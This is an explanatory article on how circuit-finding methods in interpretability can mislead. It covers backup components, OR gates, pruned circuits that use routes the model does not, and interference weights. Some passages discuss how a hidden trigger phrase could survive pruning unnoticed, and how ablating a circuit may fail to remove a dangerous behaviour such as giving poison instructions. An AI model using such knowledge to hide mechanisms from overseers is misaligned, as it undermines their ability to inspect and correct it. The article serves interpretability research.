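Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of behaviour. On a subject-verb agreement task, Li inserted the predicted features into the model and compared the effect with that of the real ablation. The mean error in the logit difference was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change.

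The cause is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. When two features swap places, the autoencoder's description of the activation changes a lot, even if the activation itself barely moves. The error must then change by nearly the opposite amount. Li's test kept the old error, so the full swap entered the model with nothing to cancel it. Attribution graphs also treat their error nodes as constants. The test covers one task on one small model, but it shows that a feature switching on in the graph can partly be an artefact of the autoencoder.

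The same omission probably explains some of the decay with depth. To predict an ablation's effect two layers later, Li first carried the change through the middle layer's features, which gave an error of 0.884 with the standard graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Carrying the change through the model's own activations instead, again with a linear approximation, reduced the error to 0.053. Nearly all of the error therefore came from what the middle layer's features left out.

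### Two routes to the same result

Redundancy causes a different kind of failure, which would remain even if every feature were perfect. Suppose component B acts as an OR gate, becoming active if it receives a signal from A₁ or A₂, and on a normal prompt it receives both.

1. Ablate A₁. The signal from A₂ keeps B active, so the output doesn't change and A₁ scores zero.
2. Restore A₁ and ablate A₂. B stays active again, so A₂ also scores zero.
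3. Ablate both. B switches off and the output changes.

Both edges therefore get low single-edge scores, while a search like ACDC keeps one of them, say A₂. The resulting circuit is faithful, but A₂ looks indispensable in it, even though ablating A₂ in the full model has no effect.

Backups in real models can also become stronger after an ablation, as the Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit do. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) found that ablating the regular Name Movers had an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. A ranking based on these scores would put the backups first. McGrath and colleagues (2023) used the term "Hydra effect" for self-repair in which later layers compensate for an ablated one.

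To see past the repair, Vaidyanathan and colleagues hold some later components at the values they had before the ablation, so that those components cannot compensate. They call them witnesses, a term from the philosophy of causation. If M is the ablated set and W the witnesses, the effect becomes

Y(intact model) − Y(M ablated, W held at its original values)

where Y is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. Because nobody knows in advance which components will compensate, they average over random choices of W. The regular Name Movers then scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

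The scores with witnesses show which heads produce the behaviour in the unablated model, while the scores without witnesses predict the effect of an ablation. A developer who saw only the score of 1.16 would greatly overestimate the effect of ablating the Name Movers.

Features have backups as well. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, ablated transcoder features one at a time and found that many had no effect at all. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any. To find features that matter jointly, they measure the synergy between two features a and b:

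R({a, b}) − R({a}) − R({b})

where R is how much of the model's performance the features restore. In one example from Llama, a feature for words starting with J fell just below the pruning cut-off. It had a synergy of +0.156 with a feature for given names, because each made the other more useful, and −0.375 with a feature for "Jacob", which carries much of the same information.

Their method moves features like this one back into the circuit when they have strong positive synergy with features already there. For circuits of 50 features on the IOI task, this reduced the KL divergence from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma. The gain had disappeared when circuits reached 200 features. The method counts negative synergy as zero, so it does not search for backups.

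### Finding both sides of an OR gate

Every ablation described so far starts from a normal run and removes a signal, which researchers call noising. Denoising starts from a run on the corrupted prompt and restores one clean signal. This makes the OR gate in the example above easy to detect, because restoring either A₁ or A₂ alone is enough to activate B.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this difference to sort edges into three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER sums them.

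| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output changes | No change |
| OR | No change | Output changes |
| ADDER | Output changes partly | Output changes partly |

One approach runs a circuit-finding method twice, once with noising and once with denoising, and combines the results. Edges that appear only under noising belong to AND gates, those only under denoising to OR gates, and those under both to ADDERs. The two circuits need about the same number of edges, because otherwise some ADDER edges will appear only in the larger one and be mislabelled.

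Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the combination on three tasks in GPT-2 small, using ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model's performance more than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone. The difference was greatest for EAP, which under noising misses both sides of an OR gate. The combined circuits also varied less between random runs. For 5,000-edge IOI circuits from Edge Pruning, two runs disagreed on about 510 fewer edges on average.

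In the IOI circuit, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the combined circuits were no more faithful than those from noising alone. A researcher who checks only faithfulness would therefore see no reason to prefer them.

Even the combined method can miss a backup. Suppose B needs a signal from A₃ and from at least one of A₁ and A₂. Ablating A₁ has no effect on B, because A₂ still supplies a signal. Restoring A₁ in a corrupted run also has no effect, because A₃ is still missing. A₁ and A₂ therefore score zero in both directions, although ablating them together would switch B off. Chen, Yang and colleagues assume in their analysis that gates feed directly into the output and that signals are either present or absent, while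 real components often respond by degrees.

### Does removing the circuit remove the behaviour?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure this directly with a score they call kill:

kill = [Y(intact) − Y(circuit ablated)] / [Y(intact) − Y(everything ablated)]

Y is now the average logit difference over a set of test prompts, and "everything" means all the components that were candidates for the circuit, which in most of the experiments are the attention heads. A score of 1 means that ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating all the candidates, which is essentially the newer definition of completeness. The rest of the model can respond to the ablation, so any backup components can take over. A second score, called net, subtracts the average damage the same ablation does to other tasks.

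The search method, JuntaLearner, ablates attention heads in groups. It gives each head a number that sets its chance of being picked, draws many groups, and raises the numbers for heads in the groups whose ablation did the most damage. It then repeats this with smaller groups, going from 142 of the 1,024 heads down to 7 on Llama-3.1-8B. A large group sometimes contains both a head and its backup, so ablating the group reveals an effect that ablating either head alone does not.

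The table shows average scores for five tasks on each of three models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. Each score combines results from circuits of different sizes, with extra weight on small ones. The kill and net scores cover circuits of 1 to about 25 heads, so a kill score of 0.65 does not mean that 35% of the behaviour survives the largest ablation.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Worst net score |
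|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Ablating each head separately | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely beat the simpler method of ablating each head separately. Its clearest advantage was speed on the largest model, where it took at most 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 for separate ablation. It was slower on the two smaller models. Redundancy seems to do less harm to the ranking of attention heads on these tasks than the Name Mover example suggests.

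JuntaLearner does not use witnesses by default, and holding all eligible witnesses fixed lowered kill on all three models. A likely reason is that witnesses highlight the heads that normally produce a behaviour, while disabling the behaviour also requires removing the backup heads.

Matryoshka Attribution nearly matched the best methods on faithfulness but did worse on kill and net. It learns by ablating everything outside the circuit, as the faithfulness metric does, whereas JuntaLearner ablates the circuit itself. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the circuit that best reproduces a behaviour is not necessarily the one to remove to disable it.

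Ablating components that several tasks share can also produce a high kill score. On Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG matched the strongest methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. It tended to pick the same heads for different tasks, so ablating them often harmed other tasks more than the intended one.

### Switching off a dangerous behaviour

Suppose a developer finds a small, faithful circuit for giving instructions on how to make a poison, and ablates it. If the model has a second route to the same answer, the circuit may omit it, and the model may still give the instructions. Conversely, if refusal had two routes and the graph showed only one, the graph would overstate how easily damage to that route could disable refusal.

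A high kill score does not rule out the first problem, partly because the score is based on logits. Suppose the model favours a dangerous token over a safe one by 4 logits, or about 55 to 1, and ablating everything reduces the lead to zero. A kill score of 0.9 leaves a lead of 0.4 logits, so the dangerous token is still 1.5 times as probable as the safe one. Like faithfulness, kill averages over prompts, so it can hide rare failures.

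A more careful developer would search for the circuit by both noising and denoising, then ablate all of it in the full model and let the activations of the other components change in response. They would then repeat the search on the ablated model, because a backup that has taken over now has an effect of its own and should be easier to find. This may take several rounds, and the developer would check unrelated tasks after each one because every extra ablation can damage abilities they want to keep. The search would still miss a route that responds only to requests in another language if all the test prompts were in English.

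## Pruned circuits that reach the right output by a different route

A pruned circuit can leave out the model's backup routes, and it can also reach the right answer by a computation that the full model never uses. This can happen because a search for the smallest circuit with low task loss can select any set of deletions, including one whose errors cancel out.

Suppose a model's preference for the right answer, in logits, has three sources. M is the mechanism that does the task, *a* responds to an incidental cue, and *b* offsets *a*:

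| Part | Nodes | Test prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 50 | +2 | +2 |
| *a* | 1 | +2 | −2 |
| *b* | 1 | −2 | +2 |
| Whole model | 52 | +2 | +2 |
| Circuit with only *a* | 1 | +2 | −2 |

In the full model, *a* and *b* always cancel, so the answer depends on M. On the test prompts, a circuit containing only *a* matches the full model's score with one node instead of 52. Deleting M lowers the score by 2 and deleting *b* raises it by 2, so deleting both leaves the score unchanged. On other prompts, the circuit ranks the wrong answer above the right one.

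A large graph offers many opportunities for such accidents. With 1,000 nodes, there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 of them.

### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to get small circuits by changing the model instead of the method for finding circuits. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

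They wrote 20 tasks with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask over the nodes, much as Edge Pruning does over edges, to find the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 nats, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. They mean-ablated all nodes outside the circuit, using averages over the training data. At equal task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted code about equally well.

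The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues found that their circuits could do the task with everything else ablated, and that ablating only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance. They also used one circuit to predict a failure. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is the best evidence of the three because it comes from testing the whole model on inputs not used in the pruning.

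Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits do not meet a stricter standard, under which an irrelevant node could take any value that it takes on ordinary text. In early tests, this standard was much harder to meet than mean ablation. They argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because unusual activations should harm performance far more often than they help. This argument is less reassuring for a circuit found by search than for one chosen in advance, because a search tries many sets of deletions and keeps the ones that help.

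### A replication with less reassuring results

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the experiment with weight-sparse models trained on simple stories. In earlier work, masking alone had made vision networks with random weights perform well, so he suspected that pruning could create circuits that the original model did not contain.

He used three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified version of indirect object identification (IOI), and choosing between a question mark and a full stop. The main result mostly held. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, but on the third only two of the sparse models did. He used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation.

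He then replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense version, in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% on the designated answer. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring, but 30 is still very few for a task that the model had no reason to learn. Comparing the circuit's output with the model's would immediately show that they differ, but the pruning objective doesn't include this comparison and rewards only the designated answers.

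Other circuits did a real task differently from the original model. In the original model, one attention head attends from the last token back to the name. A pruned pronoun circuit kept this head but none of the nodes that direct its attention, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the only value nodes it kept from the head were ones that activate strongly on names and hardly at all on other words. A reader of this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to attend specifically to the name.

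Pruning also changed the meaning of some nodes. One node in an IOI circuit activated negatively on women's names, but in the original model it activated positively on men's names. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

The most worrying result for safety concerns prompts that were missing from the pruning data. The IOI prompts had the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", to match the first name. In the pruning data, the two names always had opposite genders, so two rules gave the right answer:

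- Use the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Use the pronoun that does not match the second name.

When both names have the same gender, the second rule always gives the wrong answer. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts, so it must mostly have used the first rule. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times, changing only the random seed for the starting point, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of those 77 circuits still gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts.

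Rai and colleagues also found circuits that failed on variants of their task, but here the circuit follows a rule that contradicts the model's behaviour. The same could happen with refusal. If every harmful request in the pruning data mentioned a weapon and no harmless request did, a circuit could reach a low loss by detecting mentions of weapons, even if the model detects something else.

### The role of normalisation

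Layer normalisation may explain part of the problem. A transformer rescales the final residual stream to a standard size before producing its output. Pruning removes most of what the components add to the stream, so the rescaling magnifies what remains.

Suppose the full model's final vector has length 10, with a component of 2 in the direction of the right answer. A circuit produces a vector of length 0.5, with a component of 0.4 in that direction. If normalisation scales both vectors to length 10, the circuit's component grows from 0.4, a fifth of the full model's, to 8, which is four times the full model's.

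To test this, the researcher recorded the scaling factors in the original model and imposed them on the pruned one. The circuits became much larger at the same loss, as the explanation predicts. On same-gender prompts, fixing the factors improved the circuits' behaviour in the larger of two models and worsened it in the smaller one. He had tuned the pruning settings once per model and task and reused them for all 100 runs, so luck in the tuning could account for the difference.

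He concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that his results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is worthwhile. He also suspects that mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues used, would have given more faithful circuits, but would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. His results therefore cast doubt on the search for ever smaller circuits more than on the circuits that Gao and colleagues examined by hand. He expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, because their pruning rule does not directly optimise task loss, but he did not test them.

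### Different circuits for the same task

Dense models have the same problem. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for several indirect object identification (IOI) circuits, penalising the reuse of edges from circuits already found. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each preferred the right name on every prompt when all edges outside the circuit were zero-ablated. The two shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues call this overlap close to chance, though two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges.

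They argue that such circuits differ from backups because both are active during normal operation. One of their results makes this doubtful. Removing the first circuit from the full model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly below chance. Either the 96 edges the circuits share are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

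Across 20 runs with the penalty, circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, and only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Three of those 11 edges alone reached 86.7% accuracy. They run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the value input of one attention head, and from that head to the output.

That head is a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the score of the right answer in the full model. It probably helps here because pruning has removed the inputs that direct its attention. If it attends equally to all the earlier tokens and lowers the score of every name among them, the wrong name's score falls more because that name occurs twice and the right one only once. Chen, Jin and colleagues also removed the three edges from the full model one at a time, and accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two together reduced it to about 31%.

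A counting argument may explain why many different circuits reach the right output. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's preference for the right answer, a circuit's score is the sum of its edges' contributions. Twenty edges have about a million subsets. If the sums all lie between −10 and 10, an interval of width 0.001 contains about 50 subsets on average. A real model has tens of thousands of edges, and a circuit only has to keep the right answer ahead, not match an exact score. The argument shows that many circuits will have nearly the same score, but not that the model uses each of them.

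A stricter objective makes the results more consistent. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from several random starting points, once with a loss based only on the task's answers and once with the KL divergence from the full model:

| Task | Objective | Average edges | Smallest overlap between two circuits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Task loss | 320 | 6% | 98.7% |
| IOI | KL divergence | 499 | 34% | 97.0% |
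| Python documentation | Task loss | 1,749 | 11% | 99.8% |
| Python documentation | KL divergence | 3,428 | 34% | 88.3% |

Pruning with task loss produces the best circuits on both tasks by size and accuracy, but those circuits also depend most on the random seed. Even with KL divergence, two circuits for the same task could differ in most of their edges, so a single published circuit is best read as one of several candidates.

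### Every component present, but the wrong answer

A model can also keep every component of a circuit and still lose the behaviour. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) deleted attention heads or MLP neurons from GPT-2 small, as an engineer might to reduce the compute it needs, and did not retrain it. They chose the parts either at random or by the size of their weights. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

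| Deleted parts | IOI accuracy | Logit difference | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 2.94 | 11.5 |
| 30% of neurons, by size | 17.7% | −2.48 | 74.6 |
| 70% of neurons, by size | 42.2% | −0.69 | 18,934 |
| 30% of heads, at random | 36.4% | −0.71 | 140.1 |
| 50% of heads, by size | 45.7% | −0.20 | 41.2 |

Deleting half the heads, chosen by size, removed the IOI circuit's output heads, and the model fell to roughly chance. Deleting 30% of the neurons left all 26 heads of the circuit intact, but the model systematically preferred the wrong name. The Name Movers still copied whichever name they attended to, but one of them gave 65% of its attention to the wrong name and 5% to the right one. With 70% of the neurons deleted, the model became less consistently wrong because it could hardly tell the names apart.

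Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that the heads had lost information about names and positions that the neurons normally supply. Their explanation is shaky because it assumes that pruning removed the neurons with the largest weights, while their stated method removes those with the smallest. The reversal doesn't depend on this explanation. It shows that a list of heads doesn't fully describe a mechanism, because what the heads do depends on the signals they receive.

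The reversed model had lower perplexity than the one with 30% of its heads deleted at random, although it performed far worse on IOI. Its perplexity had still risen more than sixfold, so an engineer would have noticed that something was wrong. Faumi and Sumanathilaka warn that compression could similarly reverse a safety mechanism, but they acknowledge that this is an extrapolation because GPT-2 has no safety training.

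### Removing the unneeded parts in any combination

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for what a circuit may leave out. Most methods remove all the unneeded parts together and check the output once. The new rule requires the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of those parts is removed, fully or partly.

In the opening example, the circuit with only *a* fails this test. It treats M and *b* as unneeded, but removing M and keeping *b* gives +2 − 2 = 0, so the model no longer prefers the right answer. A circuit with only M fails too, because someone could remove *a* and keep *b*. The rule therefore requires all three parts, so the reader can see that *a* and *b* are large and cancel.

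Bushnaq and colleagues apply the rule to pieces of the model's weights. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

A second network gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for each token of the input. During training, they multiply the subcomponent by

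m = g + (1 − g) r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays, while one with g = 0 may be absent, present or anywhere in between. Half of the training signal comes from random values of r. The other half comes from values that an optimiser selects to push the output as far as possible from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. The method is called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) because of this second half.

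An unrestricted adversary would make the test too strict. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit, in equal numbers. Their effects cancel, but removing only the negative ones would raise the logit by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues regard such circuits as unused, so when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of inputs. The adversary can then exploit only systematic flaws, not the noise on a single prompt.

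### Two graphs of one prompt

They then compared two ways of pruning a graph for a single prediction, in which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". Plain pruning aims to keep the fewest subcomponents that still predict "her" when everything else is removed. Adversarial pruning also requires the prediction to survive random and adversarial removals.

| | Plain pruning | Adversarial pruning |
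|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents in the graph | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" with the rest removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| With random removals | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| With adversarial removals | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small graph is easy to read. One path carries the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. These are also the two strongest paths in the large graph, so plain pruning did find part of the model's real mechanism. The small graph's six subcomponents even predict "her" after "The lady lost". But the small graph leaves out everything that favours other words, including whatever keeps the model's own confidence down to 0.586.

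The large graph does not reproduce that confidence either. Both methods reward a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the model. When the rest of the model is removed, the large graph is further from the model's confidence than the other graph is.

A second example shows why the extra subcomponents matter for interventions. The model closes the bracket in "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. Plain pruning gives a graph of 14 subcomponents, and adversarial pruning gives one of 158. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the outputs of the second attention layer at the last token, the model's probability fell to 0.015. They then made the same removal in the larger graph. With adversarial removals of the subcomponents outside the graph, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the true result. With all the outside subcomponents removed, which is the usual way of running a circuit,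 it stayed at about 1, so that method would have predicted that the intervention has no effect.

Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same flaw affects much of the research that uses masks to find circuits. The direct evidence comes from a few prompts on one small model, but it agrees with the replication of the weight-sparse circuits, which used a different kind of model and different nodes.

### Cost and remaining errors

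The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Its dimensions imply that the network that assigns the importances has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many. Training the decomposition took 400,000 steps, and each graph for a single prediction takes another 2,000 to 4,000. Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Neither method is yet practical for a frontier model.

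The decomposition is also only partly robust. The damage grows quickly as the adversary gets more optimisation steps:

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence from the model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The adversary used only four steps for the graphs of single prompts, so a longer search might find removals that break the 150-subcomponent graph as well. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessary, or even desirable. They have no settled rule for how much is enough, but suggest basing it on the removals people are likely to make in practice. This is sensible for a developer who plans to disable a few known components, but harder to apply when nobody knows in advance which parts of a model an attacker or further training will change.

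## What the weak connections carry

How much a pruned graph loses depends on what the deleted connections were doing. They may be interference, a side effect of packing many features into few dimensions, in which case deleting them makes the model easier to understand. Or they may contribute to the model's behaviour, but only slightly or rarely. There is evidence for both, and a connection that looks like interference on ordinary text can still matter on an unusual prompt.

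### How packing creates unwanted connections

A model can represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions if it gives them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. The virtual weights between those features then overlap too, producing unwanted connections that *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls interference weights.

Suppose a model stores three features in a plane, with their directions 120° apart. Each feature should connect only to itself, but it has a virtual weight of 1 to itself and −0.5 to each of the other two. When only one feature is active, the others receive −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero, so the interference does no harm. When two are active together, each comes out as 0.5 instead of 1, which the model can tolerate if the two rarely occur together.

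Olah and colleagues trained a similar model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, twice from different random starting points. The weights that did the intended job were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. In real models, however, the two kinds of weight overlap in size, so a size threshold can't separate them.

They think alignment researchers can probably ignore interference weights because these weights aren't useful to the model, but they say this claim needs serious scrutiny. They also mention a hypothesis that interference helps cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. In the three-feature example, an attacker would look for a prompt that activates two features at once.

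### Scoring the connections of a small model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP block with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus a correction for the transcoder's errors. They then computed a virtual weight for every possible connection between tokens, positions, features and output logits, which gave 331 million weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

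They scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's output:

effectiveness(w) = ½ E[Varₚ(a)] = ½ E[aᵀFa], where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here a lists the weight's contributions to all the logits, p holds the model's output probabilities, and E is an average over text. Varₚ(a) is the variance of the contributions when each token counts in proportion to its probability. F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the output distribution is to changes in the logits. The result approximates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight that feeds a single output token j, it reduces to

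½ w² E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

where s is the activation of the weight's source. If w is 2 and s is 1, the weight scores 0.5 nats on a prompt where its target has a probability of 0.5, but only 0.000002 nats where the target has a probability of one in a million. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if its target is never plausible when its source is active.

A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when researchers ablate it. Helpfulness is positive if the weight improves predictions and negative if it makes them worse.

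The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token, however, points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Raising the logit of "utions" lowers the probability of every other token, including the right one, so this weight can only make the model's predictions worse. The harm is very small because the weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped down the list and "E" rose to second place.

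Small weights can also matter a great deal, as in a feature that responds to line breaks in computer code. The weight from the line-break token to this feature is weakly positive and much smaller than many others, but it is among the most effective. Spaces and other blank tokens have strongly negative weights. All these tokens receive similar input through attention, so the difference in their direct weights determines which of them activate the feature.

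For some features, the largest weights are helpful, such as a Chinese-text feature's weights to East Asian punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. A high effectiveness score also does not guarantee that a weight helps. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, ranking weights by effectiveness gave a lower rank to some harmful weights that connect to Arabic-script tokens, but left other harmful weights among the helpful ones.

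### How many weights the model needs

Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they had held back:

| Weights removed | Effectiveness cutoff | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 9.1 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 1.28 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.011 |
| 85% | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.070 |

Removing 85% of the weights raised the loss by about 2% from the full model's 3.38 nats. Removing weights by size did far more damage. But even ranking them by effectiveness failed when 99% were removed, which leaves about as many weights as the original model had parameters.

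These results suggest that most connections barely matter, but the helpfulness scores are less reassuring. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% helped on average, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% did harm. Many of these averages are too close to zero for their sign to be certain, but tens of percent of the weights were clearly helpful. The total benefit across the sample was about 13 times the total harm. In a separate sample, the weights with the largest effects were all helpful.

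Most of the benefit comes from a small share of the weights. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would require an estimated 2.43% of the weights, and keeping 99% would require 13.6%. But 2.43% of the 331 million weights is about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model, and 13.6% is about 45 million. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so removing them together could do more or less damage.

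Turner and colleagues doubt that a better scoring rule would make the model much sparser. They think researchers need a better basis, meaning a different set of units in which to describe the same computation. Suppose 1,000 tokens end words, another 1,000 begin them, and the model has learned that an ending is usually followed by a beginning. The rule takes a million weights if every ending connects separately to every beginning. It takes one weight if a single unit represents all the endings and another represents all the beginnings, plus 2,000 weights to assign the tokens to those units. Each of the million weights might look negligible, but together they encode a useful rule, so none would be noise.

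### What an average does to a rare trigger

Effectiveness is an average, like the usual faithfulness scores, so it can miss a mechanism that rarely acts. The calculations below use the cutoffs from Turner and colleagues and the amount of text they measured, but the calculations are not theirs.

Suppose a secret trigger phrase appears once in 10¹⁰ tokens, and a weight changes the output by 1 nat when the phrase appears and does nothing otherwise. The weight's true effectiveness is 10⁻¹⁰. The cutoff for removing 70% of the weights is 1.28 × 10⁻¹⁰, so this weight would be removed even if its effectiveness were measured perfectly.

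The real measurement used about 537 million tokens. The chance that the trigger appears in them at all is

1 − e^(−0.0537) ≈ 5%

A trigger that appears about once in 10 billion tokens will be missing from about 95% of samples of 537 million tokens, and the measured score will then be zero. If the trigger appears once, the score is 1 divided by 537 million, or 1.9 × 10⁻⁹, which is high enough to survive even the 85% cut. Whether the mechanism stays in the graph therefore depends mostly on whether the sample happens to include the trigger. A 95% chance of including it would take about 30 billion tokens, 56 times as many. A large model could still learn the trigger, since it would appear about 1,000 times in a training set of 10 trillion tokens.

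The response to a more common trigger can also be lost if it is spread across many weights, because each weight's score depends on the square of its contribution. If 100 equal weights together produce a 1-nat change, each scores 0.0001 nats when the trigger appears. All 100 fall below the 70% cutoff if the trigger appears less than once in about 780,000 tokens. A trigger just below that rate would appear nearly 700 times in the measured text, so more data would not lift the weights above the cutoff.

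The formula also underestimates very large effects, because p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 1. If a single weight raises a token's probability from 1% to 99.6%, the formula gives 0.22 nats, while the actual KL divergence is about 4.6 nats.

Helpfulness is also an average, and it measures only how well the model predicts its training data. A weight that causes a harmful reply to a phrase missing from that data has no measured helpfulness. Turner and colleagues define interference as connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, so by these scores the weight would count as interference even though it matters for safety.

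### Cutting weak activations

A threshold can also apply to activations instead of weights. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, 2026) studies the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP blocks are divided into groups of neurons called experts, and only a few experts are used for each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%.

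That figure excludes a shared expert that processes every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) explained that the test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left the shared expert intact. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

Goodfire's method selects neurons separately for each token, whereas Turner and colleagues deleted the same weights on every input. If a rare trigger strongly activates a neuron once in 10 billion tokens, Goodfire's method would therefore keep the neuron on that token. It would still remove activity that is always weak.

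Tigges and colleagues restored the model's reasoning with some of this weak activity, which they call double-negative activations. Each neuron in this model multiplies two signals, after passing one of them, the gate, through a function called SiLU. Both signals can be positive or negative, and Gerstner and Schütze (2026) found in *GLUScope* that the four combinations of signs sometimes have quite different roles. Double-negative activations are presumably those in which both signals are negative. SiLU never outputs less than about −0.28, so these activations tend to be small, and a cut based on size would remove many of them.

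Kong et al. (2026), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, found that language models use negative signals in a small group of neurons to process grammar. Ablating those signals particularly damaged grammar, while a control ablation with the same effect on perplexity did more damage to other abilities. Two cuts to a model can therefore do the same damage on average but remove different abilities.

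The number of neurons a model needs also grows with its size. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%:

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
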